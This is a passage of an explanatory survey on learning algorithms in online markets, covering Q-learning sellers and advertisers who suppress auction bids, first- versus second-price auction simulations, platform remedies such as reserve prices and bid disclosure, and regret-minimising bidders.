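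Other researchers do treat the providers' income as a goal. *A Repeated Auction Model for Load-Aware Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Habiba, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2024) lists fifteen earlier auction designs for offloading, five of which aim to maximise the profit of the computers' owners. In the paper's own design, the servers are the bidders and compete to sell capacity to users. They follow a fixed rule for the best response to the current competition instead of using reinforcement learning. The researchers chose this rule so that each round ends in an equilibrium. It is less flexible than learning, but its result can be proved in advance. It also gives the computers' owners a strategy of their own, whereas the computing sites in Tan and colleagues' work adjust their prices by a simple formula and never learn.

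Later work on learning vehicles has not settled the question of self-interest either. *TwinLoop* (2026) trains each vehicle separately with a reward based only on its own delay, so there is no load term, fairness score or shared model. But it has no auction. Each vehicle chooses between its own computer and the available servers, and pays no price. The obvious next experiment would use TwinLoop's reward in DRACO's auction, record every payment, and use vehicles that wait at random as the baseline. Tan and colleagues have published the code for their systems, so others could run this experiment.

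## Sellers that learn prices and advertising bids together

An online marketplace such as Amazon auctions prominent places in its search results to sellers and also charges them a commission on each sale. Low bids reduce the platform's advertising revenue, but if they also lead to more sales, the platform recovers some of that money through commissions. The outcome also affects shoppers, who pay the prices that sellers set.

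In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2024) simulated sellers that learn a product price and an advertising bid at the same time. Each seller is rewarded only for its own profit, whereas the vehicles had a shared goal built in. Under some conditions the sellers, the shoppers and the platform all did better than under ordinary competition.

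### The marketplace

Two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. The search page shows one sponsored listing at the top and both products below it. A share θ of shoppers looks only at the first listing, out of impatience or because searching is a nuisance, and the rest compare both products. A higher θ therefore means higher search costs. Shoppers can also leave without buying. In the baseline, a shopper who sees one product at price p buys it with probability

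s(p) = exp(4(2 − p)) / (1 + exp(4(2 − p))),

which is 50% at a price of 2 and 77% at 1.70. A shopper who compares two products priced at 1.70 buys one of them with a probability of 87%.

In every period, each seller picks a price and a bid for the sponsored slot. The auction is first-price, and the winner pays for each click. The platform multiplies every bid by a random factor, which stands for the relevance of the advertisement, so the higher bid usually wins but not always. (Amazon uses a variant of the second-price rule. Zhao and Berman expect this to matter little, because earlier studies found that learners suppress bids under that variant too.) A seller's expected profit in a period is

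θ × P × s(p) × [(1 − τ)p − 1 − 2k] + (1 − θ) × s(p, p′) × [(1 − τ)p − 1].

P is the probability of winning the slot, τ the commission rate, k the average payment per click and p′ the rival's price; s(p, p′) is the chance that a shopper who sees both products picks this seller's. The factor of 2 reflects the average of two clicks per sale. At a price of 2 and a commission of 15%, a seller keeps 0.70 from an ordinary sale but only 0.30 from a sponsored one if a click costs 0.20.

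### The competitive and the joint-profit outcome

Zhao and Berman compare the learners with two benchmarks. In one, full competition, both sellers know the demand and play the Nash equilibrium of a single round. With no commission, the price is 1.47 if every shopper compares both products, and it rises with θ to about 2.10 when everyone looks only at the first listing. The bid also rises, to as much as 0.24. Since the random factor tends to favour whichever seller wins, the winner pays about 0.35 a click on average, or 0.69 a sale. Advertising raises the cost of a sponsored sale from 1 to almost 1.70.

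The other benchmark is the outcome that maximises the two sellers' joint profit. Both sellers then bid zero, because one of them gets the top slot anyway and higher bids would only increase what they pay for it. The joint-profit price falls from about 1.92 to 1.80 as θ rises, whereas the competitive price rises. Shoppers who see only one product are more likely to leave without buying than those who see both, so colluding sellers need a lower price to keep them.

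The two price curves must therefore cross. In the baseline, they cross where about 69% of shoppers look only at the first listing. Above that share, a perfect cartel would charge less than competing sellers. With a 15% commission, the curves cross at about 65%.

### From lower bids to lower prices

The learning sellers use Q-learning, the table-based method described in the opening section. Each chooses among 15 prices and 10 bids and remembers both sellers' last prices and its own last bid. Zhao and Berman ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and varied θ in steps of 0.01.

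When every shopper compared both products, the learners charged about 1.70 instead of 1.47, in line with earlier work on price-setting algorithms. With high search costs, both their bids and their prices settled below the competitive level. The explanation goes as follows:

1. If both sellers cut their bids by the same proportion, each keeps its chance of winning the top slot but pays less for it.
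2. A sponsored sale then costs the seller less, so an additional sale is worth more.
3. Each seller has a reason to lower its price to attract shoppers who would otherwise leave.
4. Sales rise, and so does the commission the platform collects on them if the extra sales outweigh the lower price.

Learners also tend to keep prices up when shoppers compare products, which works against this effect. Search costs determine which effect is stronger. If few shoppers compare products, sellers have little price competition to reduce and a lot of advertising cost to save.

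The sellers earned more than under competition at every level of search costs. At θ = 0, their profit rose by about 80% of the gap between the competitive level and the joint maximum. In the range where shoppers also gained, it rose by only 30% to 40% of that gap. The learners thus earned less than a perfect cartel would, which matters for the platform.

### Who gains and who loses

The trade-off is clearest when every shopper looks only at the first listing, because sellers can then usefully coordinate only on bids. The table shows figures for this case, calculated from Zhao and Berman's formulas rather than simulated. Sellers set the most profitable price given what they pay for clicks, and amounts are per 100 shoppers. The shoppers' gain is their surplus from what they buy.

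| Bids and commission | Price | Sellers | Shoppers | Platform | Welfare, including shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive bids, 15% | 2.16 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 28.7 | 50.1 |
| Bids a quarter lower, 15% | 2.07 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Bids half as high, 15% | 1.99 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 28.4 | 68.3 |
| Zero bids, 15% | 1.86 | 37.0 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 79.9 |
| Zero bids, 30% | 1.97 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 31.5 | 70.7 |

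Welfare can grow here because competition leaves many worthwhile sales unmade. At a price of 2.16, two thirds of the shoppers leave without buying, although many of them value the product at more than its production cost of 1. The platform takes about 0.84 from each sale, and it would earn more by taking somewhat less from more sales. But no seller will cut its bid alone, because it would lose the slot to its rival.

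At a commission of 15%, a modest fall in bids therefore benefits everyone, but the platform starts to lose once bids have fallen by nearly half. Without a commission, it loses from any fall. If bids drop to zero, the platform needs a commission of about 25% to earn as much as it would from competing sellers at the same rate.

Zhao and Berman's simulations at θ = 0.8 are consistent with this. When the commission was high, the platform earned more from learning sellers than from competing ones, although its advertising revenue generally fell. The extra commission more than offsets the lost advertising income only under some conditions, and the margin may be thin. In the table's setting, a profit gain of 30% to 40% of the possible maximum corresponds to bids roughly 40% below the competitive level, close to the point where the platform's gain disappears. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing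 Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* summarises the research more generously, reporting the net gain as a general result.

A field experiment suggests that real platforms would be worse off without advertising revenue. According to *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, an unnamed e-commerce platform hid all sponsored listings from 3% of its visitors. The advertisements reduced the total number of transactions, as one would expect from the model, but the platform earned more from them than it lost in commission. Because the experiment removed advertising entirely, it doesn't show what would happen if bids were slightly lower. It also probably understates the benefit of cheaper advertising, since sellers had little reason to change their prices for 3% of visitors.

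When most shoppers compare products, shoppers lose, the sellers gain, and the platform may gain too. At θ = 0 and with a small commission, sales per 100 shoppers are worth 148 at the learned price of 1.70 and 139 at the competitive price of 1.47, because the higher price outweighs the lost purchases. A platform that takes a percentage of sales therefore earns slightly more when the sellers overcharge. If we counted only the platform and its bidders, we would find a joint gain here and miss the shoppers' loss.

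*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a similar danger when shoppers let AI agents buy for them. The platform controls the ranking and endorsements, the sellers control the product descriptions, and each side exploits the agents' weaknesses for its own profit. Even without an agreement, the two sides together can harm consumers more than either could alone.

### Reserve prices and commissions

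A platform that loses advertising revenue could set a reserve price. Zhao and Berman tried this with θ = 0.8 and a 15% commission. A reserve below the bids that the sellers had learned made almost no difference. A reserve above those bids sharply reduced the platform's revenue, because the sellers learned to bid below it. The sellers' profits rose further, and so did consumer surplus.

The result depends on what the platform does with the top slot when neither seller meets the reserve price. In the model, it shows one of the two products there at random, for free, so each seller gets the slot half the time. One seller could often do better for a while by bidding above the reserve and winning the slot every time, but Zhao and Berman argue that its rival would follow and both would end up worse off. A real marketplace with dozens of sellers could give the slot to a different product. Low bidders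 would then lose the free exposure, and a reserve price might work much better than it does in the model.

Disclosing bids does not solve the problem either. When each seller could see the other's last bid as well as its price, the outcome barely changed, and the small change favoured the sellers. In the main experiment, a seller's table does not record the rival's bid, so the seller cannot directly punish a high bid. Bids still fell, so direct punishment cannot be the reason they are low there. This is bid suppression, but it is doubtful whether it meets the stricter definitions of tacit collusion.

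A higher commission works better. It raises product prices and lowers both the sellers' profits and the shoppers' surplus, but Zhao and Berman found that both groups still did better than under competition at the same rate. For sellers and shoppers facing an actual increase, the relevant comparison is with competition at the old rate. The last row of the table shows that, with zero bids, doubling the commission to 30% leaves the platform, the sellers and the shoppers all better off than competitive bidding at 15%. That result does not depend on learning, since a platform in this model could achieve it by abolishing the auction and raising its commission. The model's two products are identical in quality, so the auction has no useful sorting to do.

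### Prices on Amazon

Zhao and Berman also looked for the predicted pattern in real prices. From April to June 2024 they searched Amazon for 1,918 popular keywords every three hours and recorded the order and prices of the products, more than 2 million in all. They estimated daily sales from Amazon's sales rankings and treated each keyword as a separate market.

To estimate search costs, they assumed that the share of shoppers who have stopped by position n is 1 − exp(−λn), and chose the λ that best explained how sales varied with position. Because higher sales also improve a product's position, they separated the two effects by assuming that its position yesterday is unrelated to today's unexpected change in its appeal. On these estimates, most shoppers stop before the middle of the page for most keywords. Knowledge at Wharton reports that shoppers typically scan 15 products.

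Amazon does not reveal which sellers use algorithms, so Zhao and Berman inferred it from prices. If a product's price moved closely enough with the market average (a correlation of at least 0.3), they counted its seller as a user. This gave an average share of 31%. They then compared average prices in four groups of markets:

| | Few inferred algorithm users | Many inferred algorithm users |
|---|---|---|
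| Low search costs | $30.45 | $32.95 |
| High search costs | $93.81 | $73.90 |

Prices are about $20 lower in markets with many inferred users when search costs are high, and $2.50 higher when search costs are low, though the $2.50 difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between these two differences is statistically significant, and it grows from $22 to $27 when Zhao and Berman compare markets within the same product category.

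The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the comparison cannot establish the cause. The price gap of $94 to $30 means the groups contain very different goods, and a broad category can hold both cables and televisions. The study compares different markets rather than following one market as its sellers adopt algorithms. Prices can also move together because of a holiday sale or a common supplier. Most importantly, the regression contains no bids, profits or platform revenue, so it tests for lower prices but not whether lower advertising bids caused them, and it cannot show a gain for Amazon or its sellers.

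In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Misra calls the Amazon estimates "very reliant on assumptions" and recommends data on what shoppers actually click. Such data would also help with the gap between a shopper who scans 15 products and the model's impatient shopper, who sees one. In slides from October 2024, Zhao and Berman tried to connect the two by simulating a threshold for each keyword and comparing it with estimated search behaviour. They concluded that algorithms could lower prices in 52% of electronics markets. This figure is the model's prediction, not a count of markets where prices fell.

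The platform also partly controls search costs. Janssen, Jungbauer and colleagues (2025) analyse a platform that puts the products it considers best in sponsored positions and makes the ordinary listings less informative, which increases its income from both auctions and commissions. A platform could respond to low bids in the same way, by making the sponsored slot harder to do without. Learning sellers would then charge less than competing ones, but shoppers would still be worse off. In the baseline, the surplus per 100 shoppers is about 51 when everyone compares products and the learners overcharge at 1.70. When everyone looks only at the first listing, it is 29 even if bids fall to zero.

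### Would other learners do the same?

Zhao and Berman prove that when search costs are high enough, the price that maximizes joint profit is below the competitive price. Their simulations with Q-learning support the expectation that learners will end up between these two prices, but they don't prove it. They therefore go too far in saying they have proved that the result extends to any algorithm that explores prices and bids. In discussing limitations, they accept that other algorithms may behave differently.

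They attribute the low bids to exploration. Even sellers that start at the competitive outcome, with correct values in their tables, gradually drift away from it as they try other actions. But other research suggests exploration is an incomplete explanation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of price competition in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude at all, and adds that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning for pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that sellers cannot learn collusion while their rivals choose prices at random, because such rivals do not punish anyone.

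The sellers may instead have learned too little. A table with 2,250 situations and 150 actions has 337,500 entries, but exploration fades so quickly that each seller makes only about 100,000 random moves. Sellers may therefore try many combinations of price and bid too rarely to learn their value. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices stayed high because sellers had missed profitable deviations, and bids could be low here for the same reason. The natural test would be to measure how much a trained seller could gain by bidding more against a rival whose strategy is held fixed, but Zhao and Berman do not report this.

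If incomplete learning is the cause, better algorithms could undo the benefit. Sellers that found every profitable bid increase would return to the competitive outcome, where shoppers with high search costs pay the most. Evidence from markets without advertising is mixed. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested several neural-network methods with the same general type of demand and found both collusive and competitive outcomes, whereas table-based Q-learning colluded in every type of market.

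Slow learning is a more practical obstacle. Misra estimates that Q-learning would need about 100 million periods in this setting, or 190 years at one decision a minute, and shoppers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* found that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in some runs, but its sellers had no advertising slot to bid for.

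## Q-learning bidders in first-price and second-price auctions

Unlike Zhao and Berman's marketplace, a platform that earns only auction revenue cannot make up for low bids through commissions. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated such a platform in 2022, using Q-learning programs that could neither communicate nor remember earlier auctions. The programs bid as high as the rules allowed in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction they cost the platform three quarters of its revenue.

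### The experiment

Two bidders value every item at 1. They choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and a coin toss breaks ties. Each bidder observes only its own result. It then follows the rule from the opening section and moves Q(b), the table entry for its latest bid, towards the reward plus γ times the highest entry in the table. The learning rate α is 0.05, so the latest result has a weight of 5% and the old estimate 95%. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so the entries are much larger than the reward from one auction. If a bidder earns 0.35 in every auction, the entry for its usual bid settles at 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35.

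The table has no states, so it does not distinguish between, for example, having just won and having just lost. A bidder therefore cannot learn to punish a rival's high bid by bidding high in response.

The chance of a random bid starts at 2.5% and halves about every 3,500 auctions, so each bidder makes only about 125 random bids in a whole run. Much of the early search comes from optimistic starting values. Every Q-value starts above the highest return that any bid could bring, so a bid's Q-value falls once the bidder tries it, and another bid then has the highest Q-value.

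Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. They discarded as unsettled the few runs in which either bidder's favourite bid changed in the last 1,000 auctions.

### Revenue of 0.95 and 0.24

In every second-price run, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95. In each first-price run, the two bidders also ended up at the same bid, but that bid varied widely between runs, and average revenue was 0.24. Each bidder gained an average of 0.38 per auction in the first-price format and 0.025 in the second-price format.

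Equilibrium theory does not predict this difference between the formats. With these 19 bids, the one-round equilibrium is 0.95 in the second-price auction and either 0.90 or 0.95 in the first-price auction, as Banchio and Skrzypacz point out in a later version of the paper. The equilibria of the repeated game do not favour low bids in the first-price auction either. The threat of permanent competition described in the opening section can keep two rational bidders at 0.05 in both formats, with nearly the same minimum discount factor (0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction).

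If the bidders take turns winning, the thresholds are 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.03 in the second-price auction. Turn-taking is so easy to sustain there because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only 0.05, while a rival that outbid it would have to pay 0.95. On this theory, collusion should be a greater risk to a platform that runs second-price auctions.

To test whether the first-price bidders bid low because they stopped exploring too early, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran one simulation of each format for 100 million auctions, with a constant 0.1% chance of a random bid, or about 100,000 random bids per bidder. The second-price bidders still bid 0.95 most of the time. The first-price bidders still bid low, but they kept moving up and down among several shared bids throughout the simulation.

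### One turn of the cycle

The correction rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose A and B have both bid 0.30 in the first-price auction for a long time. Each wins half of the auctions and earns 0.35 on average, so each bidder's entry for 0.30 is 35. Then A bids 0.35 at random. A is certain to win and earns 0.65, and the correction moves its entry for 0.35 towards 0.65 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.30. After enough such trials, this entry passes 35 and A makes 0.35 its regular bid.

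B now loses every auction. Each loss lowers its entry for 0.30 by only about 0.0175, but the other entries are not far below. When B tries a useless bid at random and earns nothing, that bid's entry still moves towards 0.99 × 35 = 34.65, because the formula adds the discounted value of returning to the best bid afterwards. About twenty losses can therefore bring the entry for 0.30 down to the level of useless bids, and B begins to search for another bid. If it moves to 0.20, it keeps losing and soon moves again. If it moves to 0.50, A starts to lose and has to search as well. If it moves to 0.35, the two share the wins again and the search stops for a while.

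When the bidders share at 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average, less than before, and their entries for 0.35 drift down towards 32.5. Meanwhile, neither bidder updates its entry for 0.30, so it stays roughly where it was when the bidder gave up that bid. Eventually the entry for 0.30 is the highest again. A bidder that returns to 0.30 alone will lose the auction, but if both happen to return at about the same time, they share at 0.30 again.

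| Stage | A's bid | B's bid | A's average reward | B's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared low bid | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Small overbid | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Meeting at a higher bid | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Return | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The bidders cannot stay at 0.30 permanently, because Q-learning is good at finding the best reply to a rival that never changes its bid, and the best reply to 0.30 is 0.35. They also rarely get down to 0.05, because a bid that low almost never wins while the rival is still choosing mostly at random, and its estimated value has usually collapsed before both bidders could settle on it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which amount to staying out of the auction, a bid of 0.05 won more often during the early search, and more runs ended at 0.05. A platform that lets bidders sit out may therefore receive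 even lower bids.

### What sets the two formats apart

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested four explanations for the gap. The main cause cannot be that the second-price auction has a dominant strategy, which may be easier to learn. They made the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids and varied the weights. Any weight on the winner's own bid removes the dominant strategy, yet the bidders remained fully competitive under rules close to the second-price auction, and low bids became more common only gradually as that weight grew.

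The formats also differ in how many overbids are profitable. If both bidders bid 0.20, any higher bid is profitable in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, only higher bids below 0.60 are, because winning every time at 0.60 earns no more than winning half the time at 0.20. Random exploration might therefore miss the profitable bids in a first-price auction. But the results hardly changed when Banchio and Skrzypacz let the bidders explore only the two bids next to their favourite, one of which was profitable in both formats.

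Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether second-price bidders would keep their bids low if they started low. They started both bidders at 0.40 and raised the initial exploration rate to 25%. Second-price bids rose back to the fully competitive level, while first-price bids stayed low, though not always at 0.40.

The two formats give the bidder who is ahead different incentives. If B bids 0.30 in a second-price auction, A pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. A has no reason to bid lower, so the two tend to meet at a higher bid than they would in a first-price auction, where A pays its own bid. There, every step above 0.35 costs A money, so it learns to win by as little as possible, and B meets it at a lower bid. The same incentive helps first-price bidders leave high bids. If one drops from 0.95, the other gains by lowering its own bid to one step above the new one.

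To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz built a pull toward low bids into the exploration rule. In up to 62% of auctions at first, and fewer later, a bidder chose the lowest bid whose Q-table entry was close to the best one. Low bids then appeared in both formats. This is the weakest of the four tests because the pull was programmed in. It shows that a strong enough pull can suppress bids in a second-price auction, but it does not establish that the natural incentive in the first-price auction produced the 0.24.

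Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, dispute the explanation. They measured how many random bids two Q-learners need to reach the competitive equilibrium and stay there. When bidders explored only their best reply, the number rose from one under the second-price rule to more than 10,000 under the first-price rule. When they explored at random, including bids that were far too high, it rose much faster. Xu and Zhao therefore blame these high bids for first-price bidders' failure to converge.

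Their reasoning starts from the inflated entries in the cycle above. In a first-price auction, a random bid of 0.80 against 0.30 earns only 0.20, less than the 0.35 from sharing. But the update rule pulls the entry for 0.80 towards 0.20 + 0.99 × 35 = 34.85, which may be higher than its current value. If the bidder later adopts 0.80 as its regular bid, it wins but earns too little to sustain the entry. The entry falls, the bidder abandons the bid, and both bidders can return to lower bids. Each repetition of this cycle lowers the inflated entries, and random exploration raises them again.

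The two accounts are more compatible than Xu and Zhao suggest. Bids stayed low when Banchio and Skrzypacz allowed only neighbouring bids, so suppression does not require wild overbids. Even in the faster of the two first-price cases, it took more than 10,000 random bids for suppression to end. The original runs had only about 125, so suppression would have looked permanent in them, although Xu and Zhao used different learning and discount rates. Exploration of high bids mainly explains why suppression can last almost indefinitely.

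In theory, it does not last forever. Xu and Zhao prove that if exploration continues but is extremely rare, two such bidders will eventually spend almost all their time at the competitive equilibrium. A single random bid can be enough to leave any other resting point, and a series of such steps leads to the equilibrium, but leaving the equilibrium takes at least two random bids at once. (The proof assumes a single equilibrium. The original first-price grid has two, 0.90 and 0.95, but this makes little difference to the platform.) However, the recovery is too slow to be of much use to a platform. The wait grows extremely fast with the discount factor, and 100 million auctions were not enough at an ordinary exploration rate of 0.1%. The theorem also does not establish how competitive bidders are at such rates.

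### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

The cycle depends on outdated entries. B returns to 0.30 because its table still contains the value of 0.30 from a time when A bid 0.30 too. Banchio and Skrzypacz removed this error by telling both bidders after each first-price auction what the lowest winning bid would have been. A bidder can then work out what every bid would have earned, and it corrects all 19 entries at once:

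new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × (r(b) + γ × highest entry in the table), for every b,

where r(b) is the reward that bid b would have earned against the rival's actual bid. Economists call this synchronous updating. Correcting one entry at a time is asynchronous.

Suppose both bidders are bidding 0.35. In hindsight, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so its Q-value falls after every auction and the bidders don't return to it. A bid of 0.40 would have earned 0.60, more than any higher bid and more than the 0.325 each bidder averages by winning half the time. Both therefore move up to 0.40, where the same comparison favours 0.45, and bids keep rising in this way. In 500 runs, revenue came close to the competitive level. Bids usually stopped rising at 0.90, where winning half the time earns an average of 0.05, the same as outbidding the rival at 0.95.

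Better information lowers the bidders' profits because it corrects an error that they happened to share and profited from. The extra data make their estimates of a single auction more accurate, but these estimates are made with the rival's bid held fixed, so they leave out the possibility that both bidders might return to a lower bid together.

In 2019, Google changed its Ad Manager auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price and at the same time began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz regard this as strong support for their result. The timing fits their result, but it doesn't show how much revenue the information protected.

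### Reserve prices and additional bidders

A platform that cannot rely on bidders to use such information might try a reserve price. With a reserve of 0.20, the first-price outcomes looked much like the original ones, except that none fell below 0.20, and the second-price bidders stayed at 0.95. The reserve guarantees the platform at least 0.20 for each item it sells but does little to restore competition above that level. Bids below the reserve also give bidders a way to stay out, as negative bids did in the earlier test, and this helps them settle on the lowest valid bid. A much higher reserve would recover more in this simulation, where both values are 1 and everyone knows it. A real platform has to guess the values, and an item goes unsold if it guesses too high.

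Adding a third Q-learning bidder made low bids harder to sustain at the original discount factor of 0.99, but they returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the factor to 0.999. A platform therefore cannot rely on one more bidder to prevent low bids, at least if the programs give enough weight to future payoffs.

A rival that does not learn also helps the platform. Banchio and Skrzypacz added a random bid, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to every auction. The two learners would have earned the most together by bidding 0.50, but they mostly settled on 0.60 or 0.65. That is a clear improvement for the platform, though still below the equilibrium, which remains 0.95.

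All these tests give both learners the same fixed value, so the item can never go to a bidder who values it less. Banchio and Skrzypacz report that the gap between the formats persists when values differ. Rawat (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, also found lower revenue in first-price auctions when one bidder's high value makes high values for the others more likely. When bidders with unequal values make the same low bid, money shifts from the seller to the bidders, and the item can also go to the bidder who values it less. If two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5, breaking the tie with a coin toss loses 0.25 of value on average.

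### Coupled learners in continuous time

Simulations with 19 bids are too complicated to analyse exactly, so Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a prisoner's dilemma with only two actions, which correspond to a low bid and a high bid. Each of two players has 2 dollars and can keep them or put them into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally between the players. If g is 1.8, each player earns 3.60 dollars when both contribute and 2 dollars when both keep their money. If only one contributes, that player earns 1.80 dollars and the other earns 3.80. Each player therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does.

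Banchio and Mantegazza made each correction to the tables smaller and the corrections proportionally more frequent. In the limit, the random fluctuations average out and a differential equation describes how the entries change. With two actions and a 10% exploration rate, a player chooses its favourite action 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, so it learns about the favourite 19 times as fast.

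If both players start with the same entries, they always learn to keep their money when the exploration rate is at least

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This threshold is about 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8, well above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. Below it, a second resting point appears, which the players reach from some starting values. At that point, the entries for the two actions are equal, and the players contribute at least half of the time. In a simulation with separate steps, this corresponds to a cycle like the one between 0.30 and 0.35. After both players start keeping their money, the entry for that action falls quickly, while the entry for contributing stays high because they rarely contribute. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the errors of two independent learners "spontaneous coupling".

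They also prove that a learner avoids the trap if it corrects all its entries at the same speed. It then learns its dominant strategy whatever algorithms its opponents use, provided they keep playing every action now and then. The theorem covers second-price auctions but not first-price auctions, which have no dominant strategy. Xu and Zhao show that in first-price auctions between two bidders with a common value, bids reach the competitive equilibrium under synchronous updating, even without exploration.

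A platform can make such updating possible without publishing every bid, by telling each bidder what would have happened if it had bid differently. For a single item, it is enough to report the lowest bid that would have won, as Google does.

The continuous-time theory explains the mechanism better than it predicts the simulation results. Xu and Zhao repeated the simulations with other settings and found that less frequent exploration reduced cooperation for moderate values of g, where the theory predicts an increase. A low discount factor also reduced cooperation, although the theory predicts no effect. The differential equation keeps two learners identical if they start identical. Real corrections are random, so the two Q-tables drift apart, and once both players keep their money, they seldom stop doing so.

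### Advertisers that avoid each other's brand names

Coupling can also occur in second-price auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers and three search keywords: each advertiser's brand name and a neutral word. An ad gets a click 100% of the time under the advertiser's own brand name, 60% under the neutral word and 20% under the rival's brand name. The value of a click is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the minimum price is 1 per click. The Q-learning programs decide only which keywords to bid on, and then bid their true value. Bidding on all three keywords is a dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs both advertisers learned not to bid on each other's brand names.

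Banchio and Mantegazza treat this as market division, a classic offence under competition law. It doubles the advertisers' gains, and the platform gains too. The table gives averages per round, with the platform's revenue calculated from the example's click rates and values.

| | Each advertiser | Platform | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid on all keywords | 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Each avoids the other's brand name | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

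The platform earns more because its auction is badly designed. It ranks advertisers by bid per click and ignores how many people will click, so for each brand name the wrong advertisement appears half the time. When the rival doesn't bid, the price per click falls, but clicks rise enough to increase revenue. Self-interested learning therefore produces a joint gain, but a platform that multiplied each bid by the expected click rate would reach the same figures with both advertisers bidding on everything.

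### Suppression without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza argue that spontaneous coupling is a form of collusion because its outcomes look the same as those of a cartel that cannot observe its members perfectly and sometimes has to punish them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reject this use of the word and keep to the stricter definition from the opening section, which requires reward and punishment. They call collusion spurious when the programs are merely "missing opportunities to earn more".

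Calvano and colleagues support the distinction with simulated sellers of identical products that had no memory and could choose among 15 prices. Sellers with optimistic starting values and no random exploration settled well above the unit cost of 1. Sellers with neutral starting values that chose entirely at random at first, then gradually less often, almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. They conclude that how the sellers explore causes spurious collusion.

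This criticism applies to Banchio and Skrzypacz's main experiment, which combines optimistic starting values with little random exploration. But it can't explain why the bidders still cycled among low bids in the run of 100 million auctions, long after the starting values had stopped mattering. Xu and Zhao's analysis also implies that random exploration can inflate the entries whatever their starting values.

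Calvano and colleagues have the better case on the name, and "bid suppression" is the accurate term here. A bidder without memory cannot punish anyone, and it would outbid a constant rival as soon as its Q-table showed a gain from doing so. If the outcomes look like those of a cartel, a regulator cannot identify the cause from bids alone, but the causes are still different.

The distinction matters when the platform decides what to tell its bidders. Telling them the lowest winning bid corrects the errors of bidders without memory, but a bidder that remembers past auctions could also use it to detect and punish a rival's overbid. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), simulated advertisers with such memory in two common formats for selling search advertising. Banchio and Skrzypacz report in their survey,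 *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, that with more detailed information the advertisers tended to earn more and the platform less. A platform would therefore need to know how its bidders learn before it could tell whether disclosure will raise or lower its revenue.

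## Bidders that minimise regret

Q-learning bidders without memory bid low in first-price auctions and high in second-price auctions. Bidders that minimise regret, another common family of learning bidders, do almost the opposite. They try to earn nearly as much as the best fixed bid would have earned in hindsight. Some real advertisers appear to bid this way. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites a study which found that bids on the search engine Bing are consistent with regret minimisation.

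### External regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

After T auctions, a bidder's external regret is

R = max_b Σ_t u_t(b) − Σ_t u_t(b_t),

where b_t is its actual bid in auction t, and u_t(b) is what a bid of b would have earned there against the same rival bids. A bidder minimises regret if R/T shrinks to zero as the auctions go on. The comparison takes the rivals' bids as given, so it ignores how they would have reacted to a different bid.

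Bidders can meet this standard while paying the platform less than half of what the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example from a first-price auction in which two bidders both value the item at 1. In each auction they submit identical bids, which are 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, and a coin toss decides the winner. The average price is about 0.46, and each bidder earns 0.271 per auction on average. The best fixed bid, 0.47, would have won half of the auctions and earned 0.265 on average, so neither bidder has any external regret. Competition would have brought the platform a price close to 1. Both programs could sustain the pattern by following it as a fixed schedule and switching to an ordinary learning algorithm if the rival departed from it.

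Swap regret, also called internal regret, is more demanding. It measures, for each bid the bidder used, how much the bidder would have gained by replacing that bid with another every time. In the example, replacing every 0 with 0.01 turns a coin toss worth 0.50 into a certain gain of 0.99. That replacement alone would have added 0.12 per auction on average, so both bidders have high swap regret.

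A mean-based algorithm compares what each bid would have earned on average so far. If one bid trails another by more than a margin γ, the algorithm chooses the trailing bid with probability at most γ, and γ approaches zero as the number of auctions grows. In the example, a bid of 0 would have earned 0.125 on average and a bid of 0.47 would have earned 0.265, so a mean-based bidder would soon stop bidding 0.

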